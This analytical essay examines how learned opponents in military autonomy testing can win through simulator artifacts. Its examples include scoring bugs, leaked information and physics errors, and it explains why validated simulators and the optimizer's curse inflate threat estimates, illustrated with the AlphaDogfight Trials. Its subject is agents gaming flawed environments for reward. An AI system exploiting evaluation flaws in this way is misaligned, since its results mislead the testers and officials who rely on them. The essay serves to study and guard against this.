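# How exploit-finding opponents distort simulation tests of military autonomy

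## How learned opponents are used to test military autonomy

A learned opponent is a simulated enemy that works out its own tactics. Programmers give it a goal and have it fight the same battle repeatedly, and training keeps the behaviour that wins. Armed forces and their suppliers have begun to build such opponents, mostly to train people and help planners, but they also intend to use them to test autonomous systems. These are aircraft, vessels and vehicles that choose their own actions with no human continuously at the controls. The one being tested is called the system under test. Militaries call the side that plays the enemy the red force and the side it attacks blue, so the system under test fights for blue.

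Testers use a learned opponent to find flaws in the autonomous system, but an opponent built to win by any available means may exploit a flaw in the simulation instead.

### What a test is supposed to establish

The United States uses two kinds of testing to decide whether a weapon works before fielding it. Developmental testing looks for faults while engineers can still fix them, and operational testing checks whether the finished system does its job in conditions like those of war. In early 2024, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) completed a report on the F-35 fighter that informed the decision to put the two-trillion-dollar programme into full-rate production.

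Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, sets the standard for testing autonomous weapons. As quoted in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), it requires DOT&E to evaluate whether the testing took place in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", and whether it gives enough confidence that the builders have minimised the probability and consequences of failure. The wording may soon change, because a presidential memo of June 2026 requires an updated directive, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under any replacement, a test will still have to support a prediction of how the weapon will behave against an enemy that has not yet fought it and will look for ways to beat it.

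Autonomy makes the claim harder to support. With a crewed aircraft, testers can rely on the pilot to notice anything odd and improvise. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the absence of that operator as a key challenge, because the machine must observe, decide and act on its own across the full range of missions and environments. Many of these machines also contain components whose inner workings nobody can read directly, and the guidebook warns that their performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

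### Why so much of it happens in simulation

The most obvious reason to use learned opponents is the number of situations a system can face, which multiplies with each combination of weather, terrain, hardware faults, jamming, mission and enemy choices. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, judge it infeasible to write representative defence scenarios by hand. A 2025 briefing from CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, makes the broader claim that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many systems that contain AI. Software updates add to the problem, since every retraining or sensor change can alter the system's behaviour and require new evidence.

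Live flying cannot meet the demand for testing. The most advanced American testbed for AI pilots is the X-62A VISTA, a single modified F-16 that software can fly. The US Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight beside crewed ones. *Training Environment for High Performance* (2025) says VISTA requires a prohibitive amount of money and time for a fleet of that size. It adds that VISTA flies without real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

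DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as the constraints on live testing. A stealth fighter that switches on its classified sensors over an open range may reveal information about them to foreign listeners. FlightGlobal describes this risk as a reason for the Joint Simulation Environment, a network of high-fidelity simulators that grew out of the F-35 programme. In January 2026 the US Navy's air warfare centre announced that it had added Collaborative Combat Aircraft to that environment alongside the F-35, to begin developing tactics for using the two together.

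And then the enemy does not turn up for the test. Somebody has to imitate its aircraft, radars and missiles, and the imitations are scarce. DOT&E reports that recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models with the intelligence community's validation behind them. (Validation means checking how well a simulation represents the world for a stated purpose.)

Learned agents get far more experience in simulation than in the real world. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *AI agents pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie*, the AI agents that flew that uncrewed jet matured over millions of hours in a military simulator called AFSIM, 10 sorties on the X-62A, and ground tests. Lockheed Martin claims in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* that another AI pilot flew billions of simulated missions and finished training in hours. These figures cover development, not formal testing,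 and the second is a company's account of its own product, but the ratio of simulated to real experience is probably typical.

Few people in the field think simulation is enough on its own. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former directors of DOT&E, call it a powerful complement to live trials that cannot yet fully replace them. They also think the Pentagon can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it, which pushes testers towards simulation whether or not they trust it.

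### How an opponent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program in training, the agent, has a policy: a rule that picks an action for each situation. Usually the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The agent receives a description of the current situation in the simulator.
2. The policy picks an action, such as turn left or fire.
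3. The simulator computes what happens next.
4. A scoring rule returns a reward, a number that is high when the designers like the result.
5. After a batch of such steps, an algorithm adjusts the network so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely.

The loop may run for millions of steps. No one tells the agent how to fight.

Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give the standard mathematical form. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that fixes the probability of each possible next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

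R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t. Nothing in that sum refers to the real world. T is whatever the simulator computes.

*Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* describes a red force that Chance, Pender and colleagues trained for the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl. In one of their two scenarios, red aircraft must destroy a column of blue heavy armour, covered by air defences, before it reaches two bridges. The battle lasts an hour of simulated time in ten-second steps. At each step a red unit can move one cell on a two-kilometre grid or use its weapon or countermeasure, and it knows only what its side's sensors and communications report. Red earned one point for each blue unit destroyed and, once all the blue armour was gone, one for each surviving red unit, with a small running penalty to discourage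 delay. Chance and colleagues rewarded the outcome and left the method open so that the agent might come up with something new. They ran 128 copies of the battle in parallel for 40 million steps. Training and evaluation together took about sixteen hours on one rented cloud machine, and by the end red won 91% of the time against a blue force that outmatched it.

In their other scenario, where red defends a strip of coast, they also tried a second reward, known as curiosity. A separate network predicts what the simulator will do next, and the agent gets extra reward for reaching situations where the prediction is wrong. This leads it to explore parts of the scenario it would otherwise never visit.

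An agent can also train against itself, a method called self-play. Programmers periodically save a copy of the policy and have the current version fight the saved ones. As the agent learns to beat them, newer copies join the pool, so the opposition improves at about the same rate as the agent and nobody has to supply opponents of the right strength. DeepMind's later Go programs reached superhuman play this way. Self-play appeals to military testers because it produces a red force that is already skilled when it first meets the system under test. However, the red force learned to fight inside that simulator, against an opponent that also learned there.

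### What a script cannot do

The older way to build a red force is to write rules for its behavior. Experts explain how an enemy pilot behaves, an analyst turns their account into a model, and a programmer turns the model into rules such as "if a pursuing aircraft is close, break hard." Gorton and colleagues describe this process as slow and prone to losing knowledge at every handover. The resulting opponents are also predictable, so instructors in pilot training end up steering many of the simulated aircraft by hand.

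Scripted opponents are still useful to testers. A script does the same thing every time, anyone can inspect it, and when it beats the system under test, the tester knows which tactic worked. But a script will expose a weakness that no expert thought of only by luck, and a system tuned against one script may perform poorly against other opponents.

A learned opponent may produce tactics that nobody thought to script, and it can search for weaknesses in a particular machine with no human effort beyond setting up the search. Testers hold the policy of the system under test (blue) fixed and let the opponent (red) train against it for as long as is practical. Sofia and colleagues recommend a related method, search-based testing, in which an algorithm varies the faults, threats and surroundings of a scenario to expose unknown ways of failing. The Department of Defense includes adversarial testing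 and automated searches for outliers among the methods in its guidebook.

The clearest numbers come from research on computer networks, where test attacks cost almost nothing to run. In *Trident* (2026), researchers trained an attacker against existing autonomous network defenders, using a language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, as its planner. The attacker reduced the defenders' reward by more than 99% in one environment, CyberWheel, and cut their performance by 628% on average in another, CAGE 4 (a fall of more than 100% is possible because the score there counts penalties). It also learned to avoid decoys, the fake machines that defenders set up to waste an intruder's time. *Trident* is an academic benchmark and not a military programme, but it produced the kind of result military testers hope for. It showed that defenders that had looked competent were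 brittle, and no human had to write the attack.

### Who is building them

Much of the public activity is about training people. At ITEC, a military training and simulation conference, a talk in April 2026 offered self-learning red forces for existing military simulators, and ITEC's *From scripted to adaptive* (2026) links them to measures of training effectiveness. ITEC's *Advancing air combat training, innovations in virtual simulation and red agent development* (2025) described red agents that had flown against human pilots, but machine learning was only a future possibility. The Dstl red force serves planners, who want to know how an enemy might respond to a proposed move.

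Training and planning can tolerate a good deal of unrealistic behaviour from a learned opponent. A trainee can ignore an implausible enemy manoeuvre, an instructor can stop the exercise, and a planner can reject a silly suggestion. A test, however, produces a finding about a machine, and that finding reaches people who never watched the simulated fight.

There is much less public evidence of learned opponents in tests of military systems. The nearest case dates from December 2022, when AI agents flew the real X-62A in dogfights against simulated "AI red-team agents", according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The AI agents came from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA had earlier staged the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which a learned agent beat an Air Force pilot in simulation. The phrase "AI red-team agents" does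 not show how the simulated opponents got their tactics, so even they may not have been learned opponents in the strict sense.

Some of the components needed to test military autonomy against learned opponents are in development. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* programme is developing "dominant AI agents" for air combat beyond visual range, along with fast simulation models that estimate their own uncertainty. DARPA presents the agents as pilots for friendly aircraft, but the same methods could train opponents. The programme's flights will use F-16s with the operational fleet's own sensors. A DARPA official told Aerospace America that all earlier work on AI combat pilots had used simulation in place of some part of the real thing. DOT&E wants the Pentagon to invest in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, with real hardware and software in the loop. Such a range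 would need a red force, and a learned one is an obvious candidate.

If the blue column in the Dstl scenario were a real candidate for fielding and a learned red force beat it nine times in ten, the result alone would not show whether the column or the simulator was at fault. Red might have won because the column's air defences have a gap that any competent enemy would find, or because it flew sorties that no real squadron could fly. The simulator does not model fuel, maintenance or fatigue, which Chance and colleagues acknowledge and would address by pairing it with a richer one. The learning algorithm cannot tell the two explanations apart, because the column's reactions and the simulator's omissions are both part of T and either can raise the reward. Similarly, the attacker in *Trident* may have learned what gives a decoy away to a real intruder, or only what gives one away in that software.

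## What an artifact win is and why validation can miss it

To tell these explanations apart, an engineer can change only the simulator. Suppose red beat the blue column because red's aircraft flew sortie after sortie without refuelling. The engineer adds fuel limits to the simulator and reruns the battle with the same red policy and blue column. If red now loses, its earlier win depended on the missing fuel limits.

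An artifact win is a win that would disappear if someone corrected an error in the simulator and changed nothing else. The error is a simulator artifact, a feature of the simulation that misrepresents the world and affects who wins. Every simulator also has errors that do not affect the result. An error in the colour of the sky would not matter in a duel between two radars, but it could decide a test of a drone that steers by camera.

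Red's policy has to stay frozen for the replay. If red trained again in the corrected simulator, it might find some other way to win, and the result would show only that blue is beatable. The engineer also has to replay the policy itself, not a recording of its moves, because a recording cannot respond when blue acts differently. Even a frozen policy can give a false alarm, because a neural network that has flown in only one simulator may fly clumsily in a slightly different one and lose, although a competent enemy could have made the tactic work. "The same tactic" therefore has to mean the same plan of attack, with some allowance for clumsy flying.

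Chance affects most simulated battles, so one replay shows little about the error's effect. The engineer would run the policy many times in both versions and compare red's win rates. If the rate is w with the error in place and w′ with it corrected, the artifact contributed w − w′ to red's win rate.

### Five kinds of artifact

Artifacts differ in which part of the simulation is wrong. Five fictional cases show the range:

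| Kind | Error in the simulator | How red wins by it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Missiles meet no air resistance below 100 metres | Red fires low, from three times the real missile's range |
| Sensing | Blue's simulated radar mistakes any aircraft near a hillside for part of the hill | Red approaches along the slopes, where the real radar would detect it |
| Information | Red's input includes the number of missiles blue has left | Red stays out of reach until the count is zero |
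| Timing | The program moves red before blue in every step | Red fires and takes cover before blue can respond |
| Scoring | The program counts a blue drone as destroyed when it leaves the map | Red crowds it over the edge without firing |

An information artifact is a fault in what the programmers pass to the agent, so it can occur even when every aircraft flies correctly and every radar works as it should. Chance and colleagues guarded against this in the Dstl red force by restricting what each unit could know. Scoring artifacts are the easiest to check, because an engineer can often apply the right rule to a recording of the battle instead of rerunning the battle.

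Some errors fit two kinds. For example, a simulator that checks for collisions only once per step may let a fast missile pass through a thin wall, which is a fault of both physics and timing. The overlap does no harm, because the replay works the same way under either label. The system under test can exploit artifacts as well as red can, for instance if its armour learns to cross terrain that would stop a real vehicle.

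### Wins that only look like artifacts

If the column's air defences can engage only one aircraft at a time and red wins by sending two, blue will still lose however the simulator is corrected, because the column has a real weakness, meaning a flaw that an actual enemy could use.

Reviewers are more likely to misjudge a tactic that is surprising but possible, meaning that it falls outside doctrine or expectation but would still work in the real world. For example, red might sacrifice half its aircraft to make blue use up its missiles. Few air forces would order that, and it may look like a bug on a screen, but it is physically possible. Some critics of Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise, consider the red force's opening attack on the blue fleet a tactic of this kind. An intelligence analyst can reasonably ask how likely an enemy is to choose a tactic, but that likelihood doesn't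 affect whether the tactic works.

Peacetime safety rules can also make it hard to tell whether a win is an artifact. Armed forces forbid some manoeuvres in training, such as the head-on gun attacks used in the AlphaDogfight Trials, because they could kill the participants. An enemy at war need not obey those rules, so a simulator that permits such manoeuvres is more realistic in that respect than a training exercise. But it may still model the consequences incorrectly. If red destroys blue head-on and flies through the wreckage unharmed, the tactic is possible, but part of its success is an artifact.

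### Hard cases

Some tactics work in the real world, but less often than in the simulator. Suppose red jams blue's data link and wins 60 of 100 simulated battles with a jammer that is unrealistically powerful. With an accurate jammer and the same random events, red wins 15. If the correction never turns a loss into a win, 45 of the original 60 were artifact wins and 15 were not. The tactic exploits a real vulnerability in blue, but the simulator exaggerated its success rate by a factor of four.

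Other wins need an artifact and a real weakness together. Suppose blue's air-defence vehicle cannot detect low-flying drones behind it, and red's drones get there only because the simulator gives them unlimited batteries. Red loses if the batteries are made realistic, so this is an artifact win. Red also loses if the blind spot is fixed, so the battle has revealed something about blue. Both terms can apply because "artifact win" describes how red won, while "real weakness" describes the vehicle. But the replay cannot show whether the blind spot counts as a real weakness, because that depends on whether an actual enemy could get a drone behind the vehicle some other way, perhaps by launching it from closer in.

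Two artifacts can also mask each other. Suppose the simulator overstates both the accuracy of red's missile and its blast radius, and either error alone is enough for red to destroy the vehicle. An engineer who corrects only one error will see red win again. A win that survives one correction therefore doesn't require that error, but other errors may still account for it.

The replay also works only if somebody knows what the correct simulator would look like. Engineers know how much fuel their own aircraft burn, but they may have only an intelligence estimate of an enemy missile's range. In that case, nobody can say for certain whether red's win was an artifact win, even though there is a correct answer.

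### Why a validated simulator can still mislead

Testers have a procedure for catching simulator errors before a test. In verification, engineers check that the program does what its designers specified. Validation comes next, followed by accreditation, the official decision that testers may use the simulation for a stated purpose.

A simulator can pass all of this and still hand a learned opponent artifact wins. The argument runs as follows:

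1. Every simulator is wrong somewhere, and the size and direction of its error vary from one situation to another.
2. Validators compare the simulator with live data in a limited set of situations, usually ones that they expect in war and can stage on a range.
3. They therefore learn a good deal about those situations and others like them, and much less about the rest.
4. A learned opponent does not choose situations as the validators did. Training moves it towards whatever scores best.
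5. A tactic's score in the simulator is its true merit plus the simulator's error, so an error in red's favour raises the score just as a good idea would.
6. Training therefore draws red towards the simulator's errors in its favour and away from the errors against it.

If all this is right, a simulator will tend to be less accurate in the fights that a trained opponent brings about than it was in validation.

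Validators can test beyond the conditions they expect by using statistical methods that spread test points evenly over a range of altitudes, distances and weather. This helps, but a tactic is a long series of choices made within those conditions. A full battle in the Dstl scenario has 360 steps, so a single unit with only five options at each step could follow about 10²⁵¹ different sequences. That number overstates the problem because most of the sequences are pointless or nearly identical, but a few hundred live trials will still leave most of the distinct tactics untried.

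A model that gets lift and drag right because it uses sound physical theory will probably be right about manoeuvres that nobody has flown. Theory gives no such reassurance about information, timing and scoring. A validator might find that simulated radar detections match real ones perfectly, and never learn that the program also gives red the number of missiles blue has left.

How likely red is to exploit artifacts also depends on what other ways it has to win. If blue has an obvious flaw, red may find it early in training and gain little by searching further. When blue is good, there are few real ways to beat it, and an error in the simulator is more likely to be the best option left. Artifact wins should therefore make up a larger share of red's wins as the system under test improves.

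### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have studied a simpler version of this problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than the estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. An estimate can be high because the option is good or because the error was favourable, and choosing the highest selects for both. In the closely related winner's curse, the contractor that bids lowest for a job has quite likely underestimated the cost.

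*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, places the fault in the value the chooser expects to receive after choosing, though the choice itself may be sound. This matters a great deal for a weapons test because the win rate is often the finding.

Take a case in which every red tactic truly wins 20% of the time. The simulator gets each tactic slightly wrong, with an error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The errors are independent of one another, and testers run each tactic so often that luck within the battles averages out. If they try n tactics and pick the one with the highest win rate, that tactic will on average appear to win

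20 + 5·m(n) per cent of its battles,

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, give 1.54 for ten draws. The same calculation gives about 3.24 for a thousand and 4.86 for a million.

| Tactics tried | m(n) | Apparent win rate of the best-looking tactic | True win rate |
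|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 28% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 36% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 44% | 20% |

By ordinary standards, this is a decent simulator. It is right on average and within 5 points for about two tactics in three. A validator who compared 30 randomly chosen tactics with the truth would probably find an average error of less than two points. But after a search through a million tactics, the simulator makes red look more than twice as dangerous as it is.

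Running the winning tactic again would not reveal the problem. Repetition reduces random error. If a tactic wins 20% of the time in the simulator, its measured win rate will typically differ from that by about 4 percentage points over 100 battles and 0.4 points over 10,000. But the simulator makes the same error about the tactic every time, so more battles only give a more precise estimate of the wrong win rate.

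### What changes without the assumptions

Many tactics are nearly the same, so the simulator's errors about them are correlated. For example, it will be wrong about attacking at 3,000 metres and at 3,100 metres in nearly the same way. If the errors of any two tactics had a correlation of 0.5, the best-looking of 1,000 would appear to win 31% of the time on average, instead of the 36% expected if the errors were independent. A million variations may also contain only a few hundred distinct ideas. The Dstl red force trained for the equivalent of roughly 110,000 full-length battles, and it probably spent most of them refining a few approaches.

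The example is milder than many real cases because it assumes normally distributed errors, which are very rarely large. If a simulator is instead exactly right about 9,999 tactics in every 10,000, and the remaining one triggers a bug that wins every battle, the standard deviation of its error is only 0.8 points. By that measure it is six times better than the first simulator. Among ten tactics, the best will almost always show its true win rate of 20%. Among 1,000, there is about a 10% chance that at least one triggers the bug. Among a million, it is practically certain that one will, and the best-looking tactic then wins 100% of its simulated battles. Software faults probably resemble this case more than a bell curve.

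Training also does not draw tactics at random. It builds on partial success, so it can reach an exploit much faster than blind sampling if small steps towards the exploit are already rewarded. It can also settle on a mediocre tactic and never come near the bug. The number of battles in training is therefore a poor guide to n, and the table is not a forecast for a particular red force.

The example also assumed that every tactic was equally good, so any differences in their scores came only from error. When tactics do differ in quality, the one that looks best is usually better than average. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered a choice among three options. When the true values were equal, the overestimate was 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error. It fell to 0.54 when the values were one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they were three apart,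 while the chance of picking the best option rose from 33% in the equal case to 98% in the last. They issued the correction because an error in their simulation had made the overestimate shrink too fast.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian statistics, which in the simplest case means pulling an extreme result back towards the average. Let the true win rates of red's tactics also follow a bell curve around 20%, with standard deviation τ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the simulator's error. The expected true rate of a tactic is then

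20 + (apparent rate − 20) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both 5 points, the best-looking of 1,000 tactics appears to win 43% of the time. The formula lowers that to 31%, because only half of the tactic's apparent lead over the average was real. But the formula depends on knowing the size and shape of the error. For the simulator with the rare bug, where σ is 0.8, it would lower a spurious 100% win rate only to 98%.

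Finally, a simulator may favour red everywhere. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö consider ten options that are all overestimated by half a standard deviation. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by 2.04 standard deviations, and selection accounts for three quarters of that. They also estimated the two effects in 5,610 real decisions about transport projects, where costs overran by $2.77 billion in total, and attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias. Transport projects are very different from air combat, but the finding suggests that a general correction may achieve little. A tester who discovers that the simulator gives red two extra points in every situation can subtract them, but the distortion from selecting the best-looking tactic will remain.

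### What American rules require

The main American rules on simulation in operational testing took effect on 9 December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers any simulation whose results stand in for required live data, including models of enemy weapons. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, directs testers who use simulation to the procedures in 5000.102. The department is now called the Department of War, and its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, shows both manuals without amendments and has entries as late as July 2026. An instruction the department issued that month still refers testers to the parent rule, Instruction 5000.98.

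Under 5000.102, the organisation that runs a service's operational tests also decides whether to accredit the simulation. It accredits a simulation only for its intended use, and only after validation in the relevant "region of the operational envelope", the range of conditions in which the weapon has to work. It must state at the start how much uncertainty in the results it will accept.

The validation plan must name the conditions that validators will vary and describe any they will hold fixed or leave out that might significantly influence the results. Validators compare simulated results with live data from matching conditions, and they may not reuse data that went into building or tuning the simulation. They must justify the amount of data statistically, and the manual suggests space-filling designs, which spread test points evenly. As new live results come in, engineers use them to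 refine the simulation.

The manual also says that testers should plan their trials so that they extrapolate as little as possible beyond the live data. Where they have no live data, they can use expert review, comparison with a more detailed model, or sensitivity analysis, which means varying an input to see how much the result changes. They must discuss the simulation's results there in light of its limitations, and the gap may sometimes prevent accreditation. Reports must estimate both random uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, and systematic uncertainty, which comes from constant unknown errors and does not shrink. The simulator's fixed error about a tactic is systematic.

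A programme that followed these demanding rules would catch many artifacts, but neither manual sets out a procedure for an opponent that learns or searches. Nothing in 5000.102 requires validators to check the situations that a trained red force reached, or to adjust a win rate because an algorithm selected the tactic behind it. The manual on autonomous systems calls for tests of robustness against adversarial inputs and for counter-AI techniques such as evasion and data poisoning. Those provisions concern attacks on the system under test and give no procedure for an attack that succeeds through a flaw in the simulation.

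For now, that manual also excludes systems trained by reinforcement learning, and its drafters promised an update once test procedures mature. An AI pilot trained this way therefore falls outside the manual, but the rules on simulation still apply to its tests. For environments that mix real equipment, human operators and computer-controlled forces, the manual tells testers to focus validation on how faithfully the simulation represents the American system and its surroundings. That instruction does not mention the opponent, though 5000.102 counts threat models among the simulations that need validation.

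A careful tester could still find useful safeguards in the existing text. If the stated use is a fight against a learned red force, validation against scripted enemies arguably does not support accreditation for it. If red wins at an altitude or speed that nobody validated, the accreditation does not cover that result. The second safeguard works only for exploits outside the validated range. Red can stay within the limits on altitude, speed and distance and still exploit the order in which the program moves the two sides.

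Enforcement has become weaker. DOT&E reviews validation plans only for programmes on its oversight list, which shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), a Military Times report on a Government Accountability Office audit. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. But in May 2025 the Defense Secretary also ordered the office cut from 126 civilian positions to 30, and by September it had recovered only to 45. The auditors warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, though they did not identify a case.

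The manuals normally require accreditation before the runs that count towards the official result, but DOT&E can waive this for programmes on its list. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Much of the detail in the manuals is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive it.

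Outsiders will find it hard to follow what happens in practice. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said this was because adversaries could use AI to assemble the details into profiles of American vulnerabilities.

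## How artifact wins exaggerate the threat

An artifact win makes the enemy look more dangerous than it is. Measuring by how much takes one step more than the replay described above. Let w be red's win rate in the simulator as it stands. Engineers then correct the error, red trains again in the corrected simulator while blue stays the same, and red's new win rate is w″. The exaggeration is

w − w″.

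A threat estimate predicts how often a real enemy would win. A real enemy could not have relied on the simulator's error and would have developed other tactics, so red retrains here, unlike in the replay. Suppose again that red wins 60% of its battles with an unrealistically powerful jammer, and that the same policy wins 15% with an accurate one. Red then retrains, learns to jam from closer in, and wins 25%. The error therefore exaggerated the threat by 35 percentage points, although the frozen replay gave 45.

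Training varies from run to run, so engineers should retrain several opponents and give each as much practice as the original had. An undertrained opponent would make the exaggeration look too large. The measured exaggeration covers only corrected simulator errors, and it can be negative if an error had put the opponent at a disadvantage.

### How an inflated figure spreads

A test report can list every condition behind a win rate, but people who later use the figure may leave those conditions out. An analyst puts the win rate into a threat estimate. Officials use the estimate to decide what a new system must be able to survive, and programme managers ask for money to meet that requirement.

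Suppose the blue column must survive 70% of attacks to meet its requirement. In the simulator with the faulty jammer it survives 40%, so the programme looks 30 points short and its managers request a new data link. In the corrected simulator, against the retrained red opponent, the column survives 75% of attacks and meets the requirement, so the jammer fault caused the entire shortfall. The optimizer's curse adds to the problem, since the most alarming of several trained opponents is also the most likely to be presented in a briefing. If later simulations take the threat estimate as an input, the error can persist even after the original simulator is no longer used.

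Armed forces seldom publish their threat estimates or the simulations behind them, so outsiders can rarely trace a figure from a simulation to a budget. The best public case documents only part of that process.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Between September 2019 and August 2020, DARPA had eight teams build programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one gun fights. This was a competition, and no aircraft's entry into service depended on it. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the event from the perspective of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and ran the fights. DARPA wanted to know whether an algorithm could learn to dogfight at all, whether firms outside the usual defence contractors had good ideas, and whether a contest would speed up development. The answers would reduce the risk in Air Combat Evolution,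 a larger programme to put such software into real aircraft.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe the simulator in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*. It combined APL's software with JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly. Most of them worked on Lockheed Martin's second-placed entry, and one, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, was DARPA's programme manager. An agent could adjust the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. It received its opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rates of rotation and even remaining health, all without sensor noise.

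APL supplied practice opponents of rising difficulty. The simplest flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. A scripted one matched the state of the fight to a prepared response, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The best, AlphaMav, learned by self-play. It fought stronger earlier versions of itself more often than weaker ones, and APL moved it to a harder version of the task whenever it reached a set win rate.

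The winner was Falco, an agent from a small company called Heron Systems. Heron trained it for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills for 16 losses against other programs, or 93% of the fights that had a winner. In the final, Falco beat Lockheed's agent 16–4.

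On 20 August 2020, Falco fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won 5–0, mostly with quick kills at the merge, the point where the aircraft first meet. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight.

Five fights are a small sample. A pilot who would lose 55% of such fights in the long run has about a one in twenty chance of losing five in a row. So even w, the win rate inside the simulator, remains quite uncertain.

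### How the simulator scored a hit

The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone projecting from its nose. Pope and colleagues give the cone an aperture of 2 degrees. (Heron's engineers spoke of a one-degree cone, probably measuring from the centre line to the edge.) For a target d feet away, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

between 500 and 3,000 feet, and zero at any other distance. The rate therefore rose from nothing at 3,000 feet to 1 unit per second at 500. Each aircraft began with a health of exactly 1 unit and lost when that reached zero. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

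Two F-16s flying straight at each other at 400 knots each close at 800 knots, or about 1,350 feet per second. If one holds the other in its cone from 3,000 feet to 500, the pass lasts 2,500 / 1,350 = 1.85 seconds. The damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over that time, so it averages 0.5, and one perfect head-on pass does 0.5 × 1.85, or about 0.93 units of damage, which is 93% of the opponent's health.

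For any steady closing speed of v feet per second, the damage available in a full pass is 1,250 / v:

| Closing speed | Time in the damage zone | Damage available |
|---|---|---|
| 600 knots | 2.47 seconds | 1.23 units |
| 740 knots | 2.00 seconds | 1.00 unit |
| 800 knots | 1.85 seconds | 0.93 units |
| 1,000 knots | 1.48 seconds | 0.74 units |

Below about 740 knots, a single accurate pass was enough to kill. Three quarters of the damage came in the second half of the pass, inside 1,750 feet, so continuing the attack added much more damage. Lockheed's agent tended to break off inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange. On the 800-knot pass, doing so loses 0.21 units of damage, more than a fifth of the total available.

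The final was largely consistent with this arithmetic. Pope and colleagues report that their agent usually failed to survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, and that Falco typically finished with very little health left. When two accurate aircraft fly at each other under this rule, both lose nearly all their health, and slightly steadier aim decides the fight. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, gave Aviation Week the same explanation, saying that both aircraft were doing damage but Lockheed's let Falco slip out of its cone for fractions of a second. A win with 5% health remaining counted the same as a win with full health.

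Under the rules, an aircraft lost health only if the cone damaged it or it dropped below 1,000 feet. There was no penalty for colliding or for flying through debris. Lockheed's engineers did include a penalty for getting too close in one of their training rewards, but they added it to stop the agent from overshooting an aircraft it was chasing. The cone did no damage inside 500 feet, so Falco gained nothing by getting that close, but it wasn't penalized for it either, and it sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent.

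### Which parts were artifacts

Perfect information is the clearest artifact. A real aircraft must estimate its enemy's position from radar, cameras or a data link, and no sensor reports the enemy's health. Exact data on the opponent's roll is also valuable, because an aircraft banks before it turns. Precision matters most at close range, where the damage is greatest. The cone extends about 52 feet to either side of its centre line at 3,000 feet, but less than 9 feet at 500 feet. If the simulator treated the target as a point, a 10-foot error in the target's reported position could have made the agent miss its best shots.

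This artifact cannot explain the 213–16 record, because every agent in the contest received the same data, but it is relevant to the 5–0 result. APL tried to make that match fairer by giving Banger a display with the distance, the closing speed, both health bars and a marker for an opponent outside his view. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) called this only a partial substitute. Banger had to read the numbers and turn them into hand movements, while Falco received them directly. Software's fast reactions are a real advantage, but in war it would be reacting to imperfect data.

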